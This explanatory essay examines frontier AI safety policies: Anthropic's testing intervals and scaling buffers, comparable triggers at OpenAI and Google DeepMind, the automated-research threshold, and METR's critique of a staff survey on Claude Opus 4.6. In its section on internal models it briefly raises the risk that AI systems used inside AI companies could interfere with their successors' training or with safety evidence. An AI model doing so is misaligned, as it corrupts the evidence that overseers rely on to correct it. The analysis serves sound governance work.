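Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required the company to test every three months and leave a sixfold "scaling buffer" before a model reached a dangerous level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level.

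Anthropic (2026) reports in its published history of the policy that one round of tests finished three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts. In one field, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because the company's methods couldn't predict it with confidence. Anthropic relied instead on smooth progress, judging the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

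A sixfold buffer in compute would also have been fairly thin. Forecasts based on fine-tuning had worked for models with at most just over four times the compute, and a single improvement in elicitation could have the same effect as a 20-fold increase in compute.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush elicitation. If capability doubles every four months and a response takes three, the longer interval raises the growth that must be allowed for from 2.8 times to 4.8 times. The change is worthwhile if the extra time reduces e, the term for tests understating an ability, by a factor of at least 1.7. That is plausible, given how much elicitation can matter, but Anthropic didn't publish such a comparison.

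OpenAI and Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A compute trigger works well if a developer scales up unusually fast, but it misses gains from better tools or prompts. A calendar trigger catches those gains but can allow a very large training run between tests. Google DeepMind's combination addressed both weaknesses, although a sixfold step alone is larger than the 4.8-fold growth in the worked example.

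In the current version of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety instead. This lets a company use any evidence it has, including kinds nobody thought of when writing the policy. But without a fixed alarm level, outsiders can't work out in advance whether the margin is large enough.

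The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to forecast a crossing or catch it by testing. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if overall AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI's contribution, and seems likely to accelerate further. The baseline for that doubling is the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

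A doubled rate takes time to recognise. Doubling the earlier rate of 15.5 index points a year adds about four points in the first three months and eight in the first six, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, was about seven points wide. A company that waited for clear proof could be half a year late, which may be why the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic "expects" but has not yet observed.

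### Models that stay inside the company

Tests before release come too late for a model the company already uses internally. OpenAI's April 2025 framework therefore covered important agents deployed only internally, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used heavily at AI companies could interfere with how their successors are trained, or with the evidence about their safety.

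The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, the internal model described in the previous section. A policy that required tests only before a public launch would never have covered it.

Anthropic published its first two risk reports in February and August 2026. The second covered the period to 15 July. A model that finished training a day later could be used internally for months before the next regular report, unless the company issued an extra update, which its policy allows. An ability that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold in the six months between reports, so when staff start using a model matters more than when customers do.

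### Ruling out automated research

When a model passes nearly every test, developers need other evidence that it isn't dangerous. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work. Anthropic argued that the model couldn't easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, so the risk of catastrophe from that model or a weaker one automating research in any field was very low. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

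METR's May review, which criticized the survey, also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The sample was so small that even if all 16 respondents had answered "no", up to 17% of a larger staff might have answered "yes". More respondents wouldn't fix a shared bias, and earlier METR research had found that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

METR wrote that, based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion. But it accepted that the risk was very low because more evidence had appeared since the model's release. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and there were no public reports of it doing so. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people, offer more finely graded answer options, and publish other measures that would show change earlier.

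In August, Anthropic still judged that it had not reached the threshold, but SiliconANGLE quotes the company as saying "we are less confident in this assessment". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) attributes the lower confidence to the company's best task-based tests, which had stopped distinguishing between strong models.

METR's conclusion about Opus 4.6 seems right, but part of the evidence for it was available only because the public had been using the model for three months, so nobody could have consulted it before the release. That evidence would never exist for a model that stays inside the company, and people might not find out that such a model could automate research until it was already doing so.
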